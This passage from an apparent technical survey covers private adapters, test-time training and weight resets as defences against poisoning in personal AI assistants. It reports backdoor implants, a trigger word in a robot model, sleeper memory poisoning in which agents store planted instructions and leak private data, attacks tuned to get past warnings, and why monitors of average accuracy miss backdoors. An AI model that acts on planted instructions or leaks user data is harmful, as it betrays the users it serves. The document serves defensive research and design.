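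To prevent this, the server can label every cache entry with the owner and version of the fast weights that produced it, and reuse the entry only when both match. Standing instructions at the start of a session can be an exception. If every session starts from the original weights and divides the text into the same chunks, the instructions produce the same writes for everyone, and the result contains nothing from any user. The server can then share the cache safely, but it also has to give each new session the matching fast weights and buffer. With instructions of 2,000 tokens and chunks of 512, for example, each session would start with three completed writes and 464 tokens buffered for the fourth. Sessions can share one copy of these fast weights, but the server has to give each session a private copy when it makes its own first write.

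## Giving each user a private adapter over frozen shared weights

A service that discards its fast weights after every session also discards what it has learned about the user. A private adapter keeps that learning, and the adapter stays private as long as the service never merges it into the shared weights. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2025) contrasts this design with one in which all users' data train a single adapter. That single adapter has global scope even if the original weights stay frozen, because every request runs through it.

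### Training an adapter on one person's history

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls its version of the design One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA. The researchers started from Meta's open model Llama-2-7B and trained in two stages.

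1. They taught the model a task, such as tagging movies, by training a LoRA on data from many users, and merged it into the shared weights. They left out the 100 users with the longest histories, whom they needed for testing.
2. They froze the merged model and trained a separate rank-8 LoRA for each test user, going over that person's history two or three times.

The loss in both stages is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the user's actual answer. It is about 2.3 when that probability is 10% and about 0.7 when it is 50%. When a history contained only plain text, such as old tweets, the adapter learned to predict the next token.

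The private adapters are isolated from one another, but the first-stage LoRA is pooled, so a poisoned example in its training data could affect every user. Its training sets held between 3,181 and 22,388 examples. In the earlier fine-tuning experiments, adding clean data within this size range did little to stop a backdoor. Tan and colleagues did not test for poisoning. A provider can avoid the problem by using its own data to teach the task, as *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) does for the shared part of its adapters.

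The results for four of the seven tasks show how much the private adapter added. "Retrieval" means the software pasted the most relevant item from the user's history into the prompt.

| Task | Neither | Retrieval | Private adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 65.9% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| Tagging movies (accuracy) | 47.8% | 58.7% | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Predicting a 1–5 rating (mean error) | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.196 |
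| Paraphrasing tweets (word overlap) | 0.527 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The adapter improved all four scores, but the citation test had only 123 questions, so the gain there was three more correct answers. On the same test, a written profile of the user in the prompt reached 75.6% without an adapter. The adapter had a clearer advantage when the history had little to do with the question. When Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 least relevant items in each history, retrieval scored 62.6% on citations, worse than no personalization, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%.

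Training 100 adapters one after another on a server with three GPUs took between 12 minutes and 12 hours, depending on the histories, or roughly 7 seconds to 7 minutes per user. At those rates, one round of training for a million users would occupy such a server for between 83 days and almost 14 years. The jobs are independent, so a service can spread them over many machines.

### How much storage the adapters need

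OPPU corrects two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, and each matrix measures 4,096 by 4,096. A rank-8 correction consists of one thin matrix of 8 × 4,096 numbers and another of 4,096 × 8. One user's adapter therefore contains

2 × 8 × 4,096 × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304 parameters

At 16 bits per parameter, each adapter takes up about 8.4 megabytes. A million users need about 8.4 terabytes, compared with about 14,000 terabytes for a million full copies of the model. Keeping five earlier versions of each adapter for resets would raise the total to about 50 terabytes.

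Training state can take more space than the adapters. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter, usually at 32 bits each. Saving them between updates would add about 34 megabytes per user. A service can avoid this by resetting the averages before each update, which also removes one way for users' data to get mixed.

### Serving thousands of adapters over one model

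*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps all adapters in a server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs. The GPU computes the shared part, W₀x, for the whole batch at once. It then computes BAx for each request with that user's adapter and adds the result to W₀x.

Suppose the shared weight is 3, and Mia's adapter adds 1 to it while Omar's subtracts 1. For an input of 2, the shared weight gives both users 6. Mia's adapter adds 2 and Omar's subtracts 2, so the outputs are 8 and 4. The shared weight remains 3, and Mia's adapter has no effect on Omar's output.

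On a single A100 GPU, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A server that kept a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter handled 2.04 with five and ran out of memory at 100. Sheng and colleagues also tried merging adapters into a single copy one at a time, which was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two because the GPU lost time at each switch. A service with many users therefore has no performance reason to merge.

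*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses the same separation. Each request contains a prompt and an adapter identifier. The server places requests for the same adapter in adjacent rows of the batch, and the GPU uses a list of boundaries to apply the correct adapter to each group of rows. Copying an adapter from main memory to the GPU takes about 2 milliseconds, while generating a token takes about 30, so an adapter can load while other requests continue. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, includes this method in its *punica gpu* module. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), companies run thousands of adapters over one shared model, though these adapters specialize in subject areas, not individual people.

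S-LoRA and Punica serve already-trained adapters, which *RW-TTT* classifies as read-only during generation. The server can therefore delete the GPU's copy of an adapter after a request without saving anything, and one user's simultaneous sessions can all read the same copy.

The restriction also delays an attack, because a malicious message cannot change the adapter during the conversation in which it arrives. The message must first enter the user's history and then the next training job, which produces a new version of the adapter. The operator can check the training text and test that version before any session uses it. An adapter that learns during the conversation leaves no time for this review, and it needs the owner and version checks that protect session state.

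### Generating an adapter from a profile

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Profile-to-PEFT (P2P), a method that avoids training an adapter for every user. It uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. P2P builds a profile from a summary of the user's history and the two past items most relevant to the current request. A frozen encoder converts this profile into a list of numbers, from which the hypernetwork produces two thin matrices for each part of the model that the adapter modifies.

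To train the hypernetwork, the researchers generated adapters for many users, measured how well the adapted model predicted what each person did next, and adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce the error. Afterward it could generate an adapter for a new user in 0.57 seconds, compared with 20.44 seconds for training one with OPPU. For a million users, that is about 158 hours instead of about 5,700. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, which Tan and colleagues estimate is made up for by the time saved after 1,450 users.

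With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the shared model, P2P did better than OPPU on five of ten tasks and worse on the other five. OPPU's individual training sometimes made the model worse, as on tweet paraphrasing, where it scored 0.353 and the unadapted model scored 0.376.

P2P makes it easier to remove poison from one user's state. The adapter depends only on the profile and the frozen networks, so the service can delete a malicious passage from the history, write a new summary and generate a clean adapter in under a second. Staff can also read the profile, unlike an adapter's weights. But Tan and colleagues warn that a crafted profile could produce an adapter that subtly misleads the user.

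All users share the hypernetwork. Once it is frozen, one user's new messages do not affect another user's adapter through it, so the noninterference proof still holds. But people whose data trained the hypernetwork can influence every adapter it generates. For example, an attacker might contribute profiles that mention a particular illness, paired with answers that recommend a fake cure. The hypernetwork could then produce harmful adapters for patients with that illness, even though their histories are clean. The researchers did not test this attack.

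The experiments suggest that a provider can train on fewer people. Training on all available users instead of 20% of them brought almost no improvement. Increasing the variety of users helped more, with the classification score for unfamiliar users rising from about 0.508 to 0.560 when the training data covered 50 clusters of similar users instead of 10. A provider could therefore recruit a small, varied group and check its data carefully, especially the unusual profiles, because a few attackers could make up much of a small cluster.

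### What carries over to the next session

An implant in an adapter persists into later sessions, just as useful learning does, without the attacker having to return. How often the service should reset the adapter depends on how quickly useful learning accumulates and how soon someone is likely to notice a problem.

To remove the implant, the service has to delete the poisoned text, as with a saved conversation, or the next training job can recreate the implant. It also has to retrain from an adapter that predates the text, because the implant may survive in the current one.

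A service can also combine the two scopes and train the adapter only on material that is useful in later sessions. Leaving pasted documents, web pages and emails out of training would remove many opportunities to insert an implant, but the adapter would learn less about the user's work.

### Mistakes that reconnect users

The most direct mistake is to load the wrong adapter. The service has to match a login to an account, the account to an adapter, and the adapter to a server and the right rows of a batch. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a cluster in which a routing table lists which servers hold each adapter, and the system moves adapters as demand changes. An outdated table entry or a batch boundary that is off by one could give a user a stranger's adapter, along with any implant in it.

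Such a mix-up may be hard to notice, and an operator who monitors only average accuracy could miss it. OPPU's adapters for different users had cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, where 1 means that two adapters point in the same direction. In a P2P test, using a random user profile lowered average classification accuracy only from 58.1% to 57.0%, although shuffling the profiles lowered it to 53.5%.

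*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends that every request include a token identifying the customer and that every component check it before returning data. The server should use this token to look up the adapter and ignore any adapter identifier in the request. If the right adapter is missing, the server should use the shared model alone. The server should also not choose private adapters based on the content of the request. *SEQR* (2025) selects the adapter that responds most strongly to the input, which can work when the user may access every adapter in the library. With private adapters, this method would let a user select someone else's adapter with a carefully worded message.

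Having the correct adapter file does not prove that the correct adapter runs. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, separately check that the program loads exactly the approved bytes and that the adapter changes the computation. Their system serves one fixed adapter, so their results do not cover switching between users.

Merging creates a different fault. Suppose the server merges Mia's adapter, which raises the shared weight from 3 to 4, and fails to subtract it before adding Omar's. The weight becomes 3 instead of 2, and Omar gets 6 instead of 4. Even if the server does subtract Mia's adapter, rounding may leave a trace. If the server stores three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 leaves 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996. The trace is small, but it depends on the previous user's adapter, and traces can add up over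 many switches. Keeping an untouched copy of the shared weights and computing corrections separately avoids both problems.

Averaging existing adapters to give new users a better start is pooling, and it lets an implant spread to people who have never used the service. It can also produce the wrong correction if the operator averages each adapter's two thin matrices separately. For example, if both matrices contain only the number 1 for one user and only −1 for another, each user's correction is 1 (1 × 1 or −1 × −1), but the averaged matrices contain 0 and give a correction of 0. Methods such as PER-PCS, which assembles adapters from pieces of other users' adapters, share information deliberately and need defenses other than isolation. Compression can also share information accidentally if the operator saves memory by deriving a common set of components from everyone's private adapters.

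Users can also affect each other through the training software. Many optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum. Suppose a job trains Mia's adapter, leaving a momentum of 10 for one weight, then trains Omar's without clearing it. With a decay factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, Omar's first step changes that weight in his adapter by −0.9 even if his own gradient is zero. A shared buffer of training examples can also put Mia's messages into Omar's batch.

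Gradient clipping can let one user's data affect another user's adapter when the two train at the same time. It shrinks all gradients in a job when their combined size exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, and two users, Mia and Omar, have gradients of size 100 and 1. Clipping reduces Omar's gradient to about 0.01, so Mia's data nearly stop his adapter from learning. Each user needs a separate optimizer, example buffer and clipping calculation.

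Cached text needs the same owner and version labels as with session fast weights. Private adapters use more resources than session scope in one respect, because users with different adapters generally cannot share a cache, even for the operator's standing instructions.

Private adapters do not isolate people who share an account, because one household member's bad write reaches all the others even when the software works perfectly. Giving each person a separate profile and adapter isolates them from each other. On a public library computer, the service cannot tell visitors apart, so it should discard all learned updates after each session.

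## Choosing when to reset what has been learned

Isolation confines an implant to one user's adapter, but it can stay there for months. A reset removes the implant along with everything useful the adapter has learned, so a service has to decide how much to erase and how often. The best measurements of this trade-off come from image classifiers that adapted to millions of pictures in a row. Those classifiers went wrong without an attacker, so the results are better evidence of how much useful learning resets erase than of how well they remove poison.

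### What each kind of reset erases

The simplest reset is to discard the fast weights whenever a session or document ends. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) does this with language models that learn from documents longer than their attention window, resetting the writable weights W to their pretrained value W₀ before each document. It also logs the drift, ‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖, which is how far the weights have moved relative to their original size. In the toy memory, a write that takes the weight from 1 to 3 produces a drift of 2. After the reset, the drift is 0 and W contains nothing from the earlier document.

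A server may have to restore more than the weights. The models in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) reset their fast weights to a learned starting point between sequences, but their state can also include momentum buffers and master accumulators. A master accumulator is usually a more precise copy of the weights, which the program uses to produce the working copy it computes with. If a server restored only the working copy, the next write could rebuild it from the old accumulator and bring the implant back.

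For an adapter that lasts across sessions, the equivalent is to reset it to the base periodically. With a LoRA, the service does this by setting the matrix B back to zero, as in a new adapter, which removes the adapter's correction to the base weights. The reset erases every implant from the user's sessions, including undetected ones, along with everything the adapter has learned about the user. It can't remove an implant from the shared weights, because those weights are the base.

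Returning to a snapshot, a saved earlier version, preserves more of the learning. *RW-TTT* saves a session's state this way before a speculative write, but there it becomes clear within moments whether the copy is needed. After poisoning, the snapshot has to be older than the implant, which may go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a service keeps the last five daily versions of each adapter, and a user discovers an implant that arrived nine days ago. All five versions contain it. With the same storage, the service could keep versions that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days old. The oldest would be clean, but restoring it would lose seven days of good learning from before the attack.

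A service can also reset only some layers. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) starts resetting from the layers nearest the output, because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there. In one comparison, the classifier's mean accuracy was 37.93% when the last half of the layers were reset, 35.39% when all of them were reset and 35.37% when only the last fifth were reset. But an implant doesn't have to be near the output. In the version of Qwen3-4B with six writable matrices, resetting the last three would leave whatever the first three had learned.

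Continuous decay erases a little at every step. If each step removes a fraction d of the difference between the current weights and the base, the number of steps until half of the difference remains is

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − d)

At a decay rate of 0.1 the half-life is about 6.6 steps, and at 0.001 it is about 693. (The decay gate in Titans shrinks the memory toward zero instead of toward a trusted base, but the formula is the same.) Decay never removes an implant completely, and a weakened implant may still work. Suppose an attacker raises the toy memory's weight from 1 to 3, and the implant takes effect while the weight is above 1.5. The weight falls to 2 after one half-life and to 1.5 after two, so at the slower rate the implant works for almost 1,400 steps.

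### Evidence from classifiers that adapt for a long time

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tests adaptation methods on runs of 7.5 million pictures in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. It defines collapse as becoming less accurate than the same classifier with frozen weights, and most of the methods collapsed. CoTTA did so even though it restores a random 0.1% of its weights at every step, which is a form of decay. On the easiest version of the test, it averaged 14.9% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for frozen weights. New updates evidently did damage faster than the decay repaired it.

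RDumb combines an existing method, ETA, with a full reset every 1,000 steps, where a step is one batch of 64 pictures. At medium difficulty, ETA's accuracy averaged 1.1% without resets and 38.9% with them. Across five sets of tests, RDumb averaged 37.9%, and EATA, the best of the more complicated methods, averaged 35.5%. EATA penalizes the classifier for moving away from its original weights. On the hardest version of the test, it was more accurate than RDumb with four of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tried.

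Resets do little harm in this setting because ETA relearns quickly, reaching its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps. When Press and colleagues compared six reset intervals on separate pictures, resetting every 1,000 steps gave the highest accuracy, 46.7%. Accuracy fell to 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, but only to 46.4% with resets every 2,000 steps.

Lim and colleagues found that, on the hardest version of the test, about 40% of RDumb's resets made the classifier worse at first, by an average of 11.55 percentage points, while the other resets improved it by an average of 4.32 points. After a harmful reset, the classifier took 214 batches on average to recover. Resets still helped overall, though much of the benefit came later. Without them, the same adaptation method had an accuracy of only 0.32% on this version, instead of 9.77%.

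An alternative, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), resets when the classifier seems close to collapse, and erases more layers when the risk looks greater. ASR was compared with versions that reset on a fixed timer. All the versions built on ROID, a method that already pulls the classifier toward its original weights and scored 33.91% by itself.

| Time between resets | Pictures between resets | Mean accuracy |
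|---|---|---|
| 1,000 batches | 64,000 | 7.66% |
| 10,000 batches | 640,000 | 35.11% |
| 20,000 batches | 1.28 million | 35.86% |
| 50,000 batches | 3.2 million | 34.77% |
| Adaptive | varies | 38.32% |

The 7.66% in the first row comes from combining a short timer with the other parts of ASR, which the fixed-timer versions kept, including the partial resets and a mechanism that restores some of the old learning afterward. RDumb's plain full reset, at its usual 1,000 batches and on the same base method, scored 34.46%. The first row is therefore not evidence that frequent resets are harmful in general, and it does not contradict Press and colleagues, who found 1,000 batches to be the best interval. The results for longer intervals also rest on few resets, since a run of 7.5 million pictures includes only two at 50,000 batches.

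On the hardest images, RDumb's fixed reset timer raised ROID's accuracy from 9.63% to 14.03% when corruptions changed on a regular schedule. But when Lim and colleagues had each corruption last for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches at random, the timer lowered accuracy from 16.51% to 15.99%. ASR scored between 21% and 22% in both cases.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets weights at signs of trouble, and compares full resets with partial ones that move all the weights partway back to the base. Full resets averaged 44.20% and 43.75% with two different triggers, while partial resets averaged about 41.7% with either. This evidence is weak, however, because the preprint's figures are inconsistent. A separate table lists a partial reset at 44.3%, and the overall gain over RDumb is 2 to 3 points in one place and 3 to 5 in another.

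A designer of an assistant can't copy any of these intervals directly. At the chunk sizes that suit In-Place TTT, 1,000 steps would cover half a million to a million tokens. A user's habits also take longer to show than fog in a photograph, so the model takes longer to relearn them after each reset.

### Why a collapse detector can miss an implant

ASR's detector looks for a classifier that has started to give the same few answers to everything. It averages the classifier's raw scores over a batch, converts the result into a probability p for each class, and computes

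C = sum of p × ln p over all classes

With four classes, C is −1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and about −0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. The program resets the classifier when C rises above its own running average. On the hardest test, the correlation between C and the loss of accuracy was 0.88.

A backdoor need not cause any such loss. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes an attack on a robot-control model in which a few poisoned demonstrations in the training data teach the model to carry out the attacker's movement when an instruction begins with "!Imperio". Without that word, the robot does its normal task. If a trigger like this appeared in one picture out of 10,000, more than 99% of batches of 64 would not contain it, and the implant would not change C in those batches. Even in a batch with the trigger, the implant would change one answer out of 64.

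For the same reason, researchers measure an attack's success separately from the model's ordinary performance. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records attack success along with performance on the original task before and after poisoning. A monitor that tracks only ordinary performance can miss a backdoor because it does not measure attack success.

A detector that compares C with a running average might also never trigger a reset if an attacker shifts the answers slowly enough, because the shift would raise the average too. Lim and colleagues use the average so that the detector can adjust to data in which some classes are naturally common. Mishra concedes that his own signals, which compare the classifier's confidence and predictions with their recent values, may be unreliable against adversarial inputs.

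Monitoring the weights instead of the outputs doesn't solve the problem. Press and colleagues found that the adapted weights grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed. An implant may need only a small change, and a large drift can mean that a user has taught the model a lot.

An attacker could also trigger resets, for instance by planting repetitive documents, so that the victim's assistant keeps forgetting what it has learned. In one of Lim and colleagues' experiments, false alarms improved accuracy because they interrupted lopsided updates, but a user who loses months of personalization is unlikely to benefit in the same way. A service can reasonably use a detector to bring a reset forward, as long as it limits how often this happens. It should not postpone a scheduled reset just because the detector has raised no alarm, since an implant may not trigger one.

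### A simple rule for the interval

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how to weigh the time users lose to relearning against the harm from undetected implants. Suppose a service resets a user's adapter every T days, and each reset causes the user c hours of extra work while the model relearns their preferences. Relearning then adds an average of c/T hours of work per day.

Suppose also that implants arrive at a rate of a per day, and that each one costs the user h hours for every day it stays. An implant that arrives at a random moment waits T/2 days on average for the next reset, so it does hT/2 hours of harm. The total average cost per day is

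cost = c/T + ahT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + ah/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (ah))

With c = 2, a = 0.01 (one implant every 100 days) and h = 4, the best interval is √(4 / 0.04) = 10 days.

| Interval | Relearning per day | Harm per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.00 hours | 0.02 hours | 2.02 hours |
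| 10 days | 0.20 hours | 0.20 hours | 0.40 hours |
| 30 days | 0.07 hours | 0.60 hours | 0.67 hours |

Resetting every day does about five times as much harm overall as resetting every ten days, because the user spends so much time reteaching the model. Resetting every 30 days does about two thirds more harm than resetting at the best interval. The curve has the same general shape as in Press and colleagues' results, where resetting too often did more damage than waiting too long.

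The rule works even with a rough estimate of the arrival rate a, which nobody can know precisely. T depends on the square root of a, so an estimate that is a quarter of the true value makes the interval only twice as long as it should be and raises the total cost by 25%.

The formula is more sensitive to errors in its assumptions. It assumes that implants arrive at a steady rate, independently of the reset schedule. An attacker who knows the schedule can add implants just after each reset, so that every implant lasts the full T days. The harm term then doubles to ahT, and the best interval shrinks to √(c / (ah)), or about seven days in the example. The formula also assumes that the relearning cost c is the same for every interval, although a user probably loses more when a reset erases a year of learning than when it erases a week.

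The formula also assumes that harm builds up day by day. If an implant sends a password to the attacker within its first hour, the damage is the same whether the next reset is in two days or in thirty, so a schedule offers almost no protection. By contrast, when fast weights hold the contents of one contract, the next session has little to relearn, so c is close to zero and the formula gives the shortest practical interval, a reset after every session.

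### When the poison comes back

The calculation also assumes that a reset removes the implant permanently, but that depends on what the model reads next. Suppose an assistant reads a project folder every morning, and the folder contains a poisoned document. The document raises the toy memory's weight from 1 to 3, the service resets it to 1 overnight, and the next morning's reading raises it to 3 again. The reset removes the implant for only one night, and the model still has to relearn everything else the reset erased. The implant returns because the same text and the same starting weights produce the same update. The classifier experiments did not test for this reinfection.

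Decay has the same limitation. Suppose each reading adds 0.2 to the toy memory's weight, and decay then removes 10% of the weight's distance from the base before the next reading. The weight climbs until the two effects balance, reaching about 3 just before each decay step. The implant remains at that level as long as the readings continue.

Using chat logs to rebuild what a reset erased can bring the poison back. Replaying a user's whole history keeps c small, because the model recovers its useful learning without the user's help, but it also replays the attack. Replaying nothing avoids the attack but makes c as large as possible. As a compromise, the service could replay only what the user typed. If the user reopens an old document or web page, the service can let the model read it with writes switched off. The document can still mislead the model in that session, but it can't put the implant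 back into the weights.

Text memories are easier to overlook because they are stored outside the weights, so a weight reset doesn't erase them. While the implant is active, the assistant may save a note such as "always use the new payment address", which later sessions load into the context window. Instructions planted in such memories can survive several harmless interactions. The note can therefore reinfect the adapter even after someone deletes the original document, and so can drafts, code or summaries that the assistant wrote under the implant's influence.

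Methods that preserve learning across resets can also preserve the implant. After a reset, ASR pulls previously important weights back toward an average of their earlier values. Lim and colleagues found that this average is easy to contaminate. When they delayed resets slightly in a test with repeating corruptions, damaged weights entered the average and mean accuracy fell from 36.90% to 28.29%, below the 35.88% that the same classifier scored with no resets. A poisoned adapter could contaminate such an average without first lowering accuracy, so a service that resets for security should erase the average too.

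Once someone has identified a poisoned document, the service should first stop writing to the affected adapter, then remove the document and any notes or files derived from it, and only then restore the weights, optimizer state and buffers from a snapshot. To find the right snapshot, it needs a record of which text went into each version of the adapter. The version numbers in *RW-TTT* could serve as an index for this record. If the document is in a folder shared across a company, the service has to remove it there before resetting anyone's adapter, or the adapters of employees who open it later will pick up the implant again.

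## What isolation leaves open

The noninterference proof does not cover what a user's own assistant reads, so an attacker can still poison the user's private state through a web page, email or file. The closest evidence on how much harm this causes comes from experiments on assistants with private text memories.

### When a user's own assistant stores the poison

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document leads an assistant to save a false memory that takes effect in a later conversation. The attacker controlled only the document and could not see the user's other memories. The attack works only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* measured each step with six models and 700 pairs of documents and false memories.

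When the assistant decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories meant to change how the assistant uses its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. Later questions on a related subject brought up a stored memory at least 90% of the time, while unrelated questions did so at most 18% of the time. Across all steps, the attack changed what the assistant said in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests with related questions, depending on the model, and changed its actions in 3.0% to 66.0%. With unrelated questions, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

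The researchers also repeated some of the attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The result confirms that real products are vulnerable, but it does not give a typical success rate because the attacks were chosen from those that had already worked.

*Hidden in Memory* tested one later conversation at a time. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* also tested whether harmless use after the poisoning weakens it. The researchers planted an instruction telling the agent to leak private information when it did a certain kind of task, had the agent answer questions about up to five clean documents, and then gave it that kind of task. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent leaked the information, for two agent programs running the same model.

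| Task | Claude Code, immediately | Claude Code, after five | OpenClaw, immediately | OpenClaw, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a calendar event | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Sending an email | 93.3% | 86.7% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| Editing a document | 83.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Submitting a form | 86.7% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

The rate fell in all eight cases, but by no more than 10 percentage points in five of them. Five interactions are also few compared with months of use. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through series of up to 60 tasks. Each task ran in a new session, and the poisoned text appeared only once, so it could affect later tasks only through memory. It compared five memory systems, first with a simple attack and then with one that another model had improved for each system.

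| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the poison, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. Graphiti stores whole episodes, but its search returns short facts extracted from them. In a run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts omitted the poison. Even when an agent retrieved the poison, the simple attack succeeded in at most a quarter of cases.

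The attack weakened considerably when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The poison then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But small rates add up over many tasks, and with Memora the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs.

In all five systems, agents also copied the poison into new memories while they worked. Deleting the entry created from the original document may therefore leave those copies in place.

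Warnings work better before the poison enters memory than afterward. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, a reminder not to save rules from outside sources cut the storage rate on OpenClaw to zero for images and PDFs, but only from 100% to 66.7% for plain text. Once the instruction was in memory, a similar reminder lowered the leak rate only from 97.8% to 96.7%. Attackers can also adapt to warnings. The best automatically tuned warning that Pulipaka and colleagues tested cut storage of false preferences and beliefs by Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack redesigned against that warning raised it to 64.6%. With the same warning, storage stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

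### Why weights may behave differently

None of these percentages is an estimate for fast weights or private adapters. An assistant with a text memory can decline to save something, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did. Test-time training applies its update rule to whatever text comes in, so the service has to choose which text may cause a write.

Adapters also differ from text memories in retrieval. A text memory does little harm unless a search retrieves it, which is why unrelated questions were nearly safe. An adapter is applied to every request, so an implant could influence answers on subjects far from the one the attacker wrote about. Letta may be the closest analogy among the text systems, because it keeps a core memory in the context of every session. In runs without the added history, its poison still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks after the attack, while the effect faded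 in the other four systems.

Other differences favor the defender. A text memory can store an attacker's email address exactly, but a few small gradient steps may not store it accurately enough to use. Later writes also change the same weights and may gradually erase the implant.

There is some evidence that false facts in weights can last. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that language models trained further on poisoned text kept giving the false answer even as their language broke down into repetition. That experiment involved prolonged training of ordinary weights, with far more exposure to poisoned text than one document would give an adapter. Still, it suggests that a service can't count on a model's general degradation to remove a false fact before the model loses useful abilities.

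### Harm before the reset

Resetting the weights at the end of a session cannot undo what the assistant has already done, such as sending an email. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, agents leaked information in the same session in which they read the poisoned file, at rates from 6.4% to 73.9% depending on the agent program and the model. These agents had frozen weights, so the file affected them only through the context window. Assistants that don't update their weights therefore face the same risk.

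Fast weights can add to the risk that remains after isolation. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that temporary weight updates can weaken a model's refusals even when the service discards the updates afterward. In a long session, fast weights may also retain what the model learned from a malicious page after that page has left the context window.

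Poison read in an uneventful session can still cause harm later. Yang and colleagues found that the simple attack did more harm in the session where the agent read the poison than in the average later task, but the improved attack did more harm in later tasks in all five systems. Agents using A-MEM, for example, carried out the attacker's aim in 19.4% of the sessions in which they read the poison and in 44.0% of later tasks. An operator who checks only the session in which a document arrives would therefore miss much of the damage.

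Protection within the session has to come from controls that do not depend on the updated weights. The service can ask the user to confirm payments, new recipients and deletions through ordinary software that the model cannot rewrite. It can also run its safety filter as a separate model with frozen weights, and it can turn off weight updates for high-risk tasks.

### One document, many separate infections

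Isolation prevents one write from reaching everyone, but a popular document can cause a separate write for each reader. The expected number of poisoned users is

number of users × share whose assistants read the document × chance that reading it writes the implant

If a service has a million users, 0.5% of them open the document, and each opening has a 20% chance of causing a write, the expected number of poisoned users is 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 1,000. If the implant later takes effect for half of them, 500 users are harmed. With shared weights, a single write could have exposed all one million.

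An attack that poisons 1,000 users on average can have very different outcomes. If each of 5,000 users has an independent 20% chance of being poisoned, the total will nearly always fall between 940 and 1,060. But all the assistants run on the same shared weights and use the same update rule. In the extreme case, a document works on every assistant or on none. If one document in five works, the average is still 1,000, but each document poisons either all 5,000 users or none. An attacker with an ordinary account can test drafts on their own assistant and publish only one that works.

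Private adapters make the assistants somewhat different from one another, but nobody knows how much protection that provides. Differences between whole models provided little protection in the text-memory experiments. The attacks that Yang and colleagues improved using GPT-5.6 Luna also affected later tasks with three models from other families or sizes, though the rates varied.

Each affected user may notice only one odd answer, and a monitor that checks one adapter at a time cannot connect the cases. The operator can connect them if the record of each adapter's training text includes a fingerprint of every outside document. When one user reports a problem, staff can look up the fingerprint and find everyone whose assistant learned from the same file. An attacker can defeat an exact fingerprint by giving each reader a slightly different copy, so the record also needs the document's source.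 The service could also delay learning from a document that has suddenly appeared in many accounts, to give staff time to examine it.

### Spread through what assistants write

A poisoned assistant can still pass the implant on through its writing. If it drafts a report that contains the attacker's text, and a colleague's assistant learns from that report, the colleague's assistant then has the implant too, even though isolation has kept weight updates from passing between the two users.

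Let c be the number of other users whom each affected assistant's text reaches, and let s be the probability that one of their assistants writes the implant into its own state. Each case then causes cs new cases on average. If c is 4 and s is 0.2, this spread factor is 0.8. One initial case, or seed, leads to 0.8 further cases, then 0.64, then 0.512, and the total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

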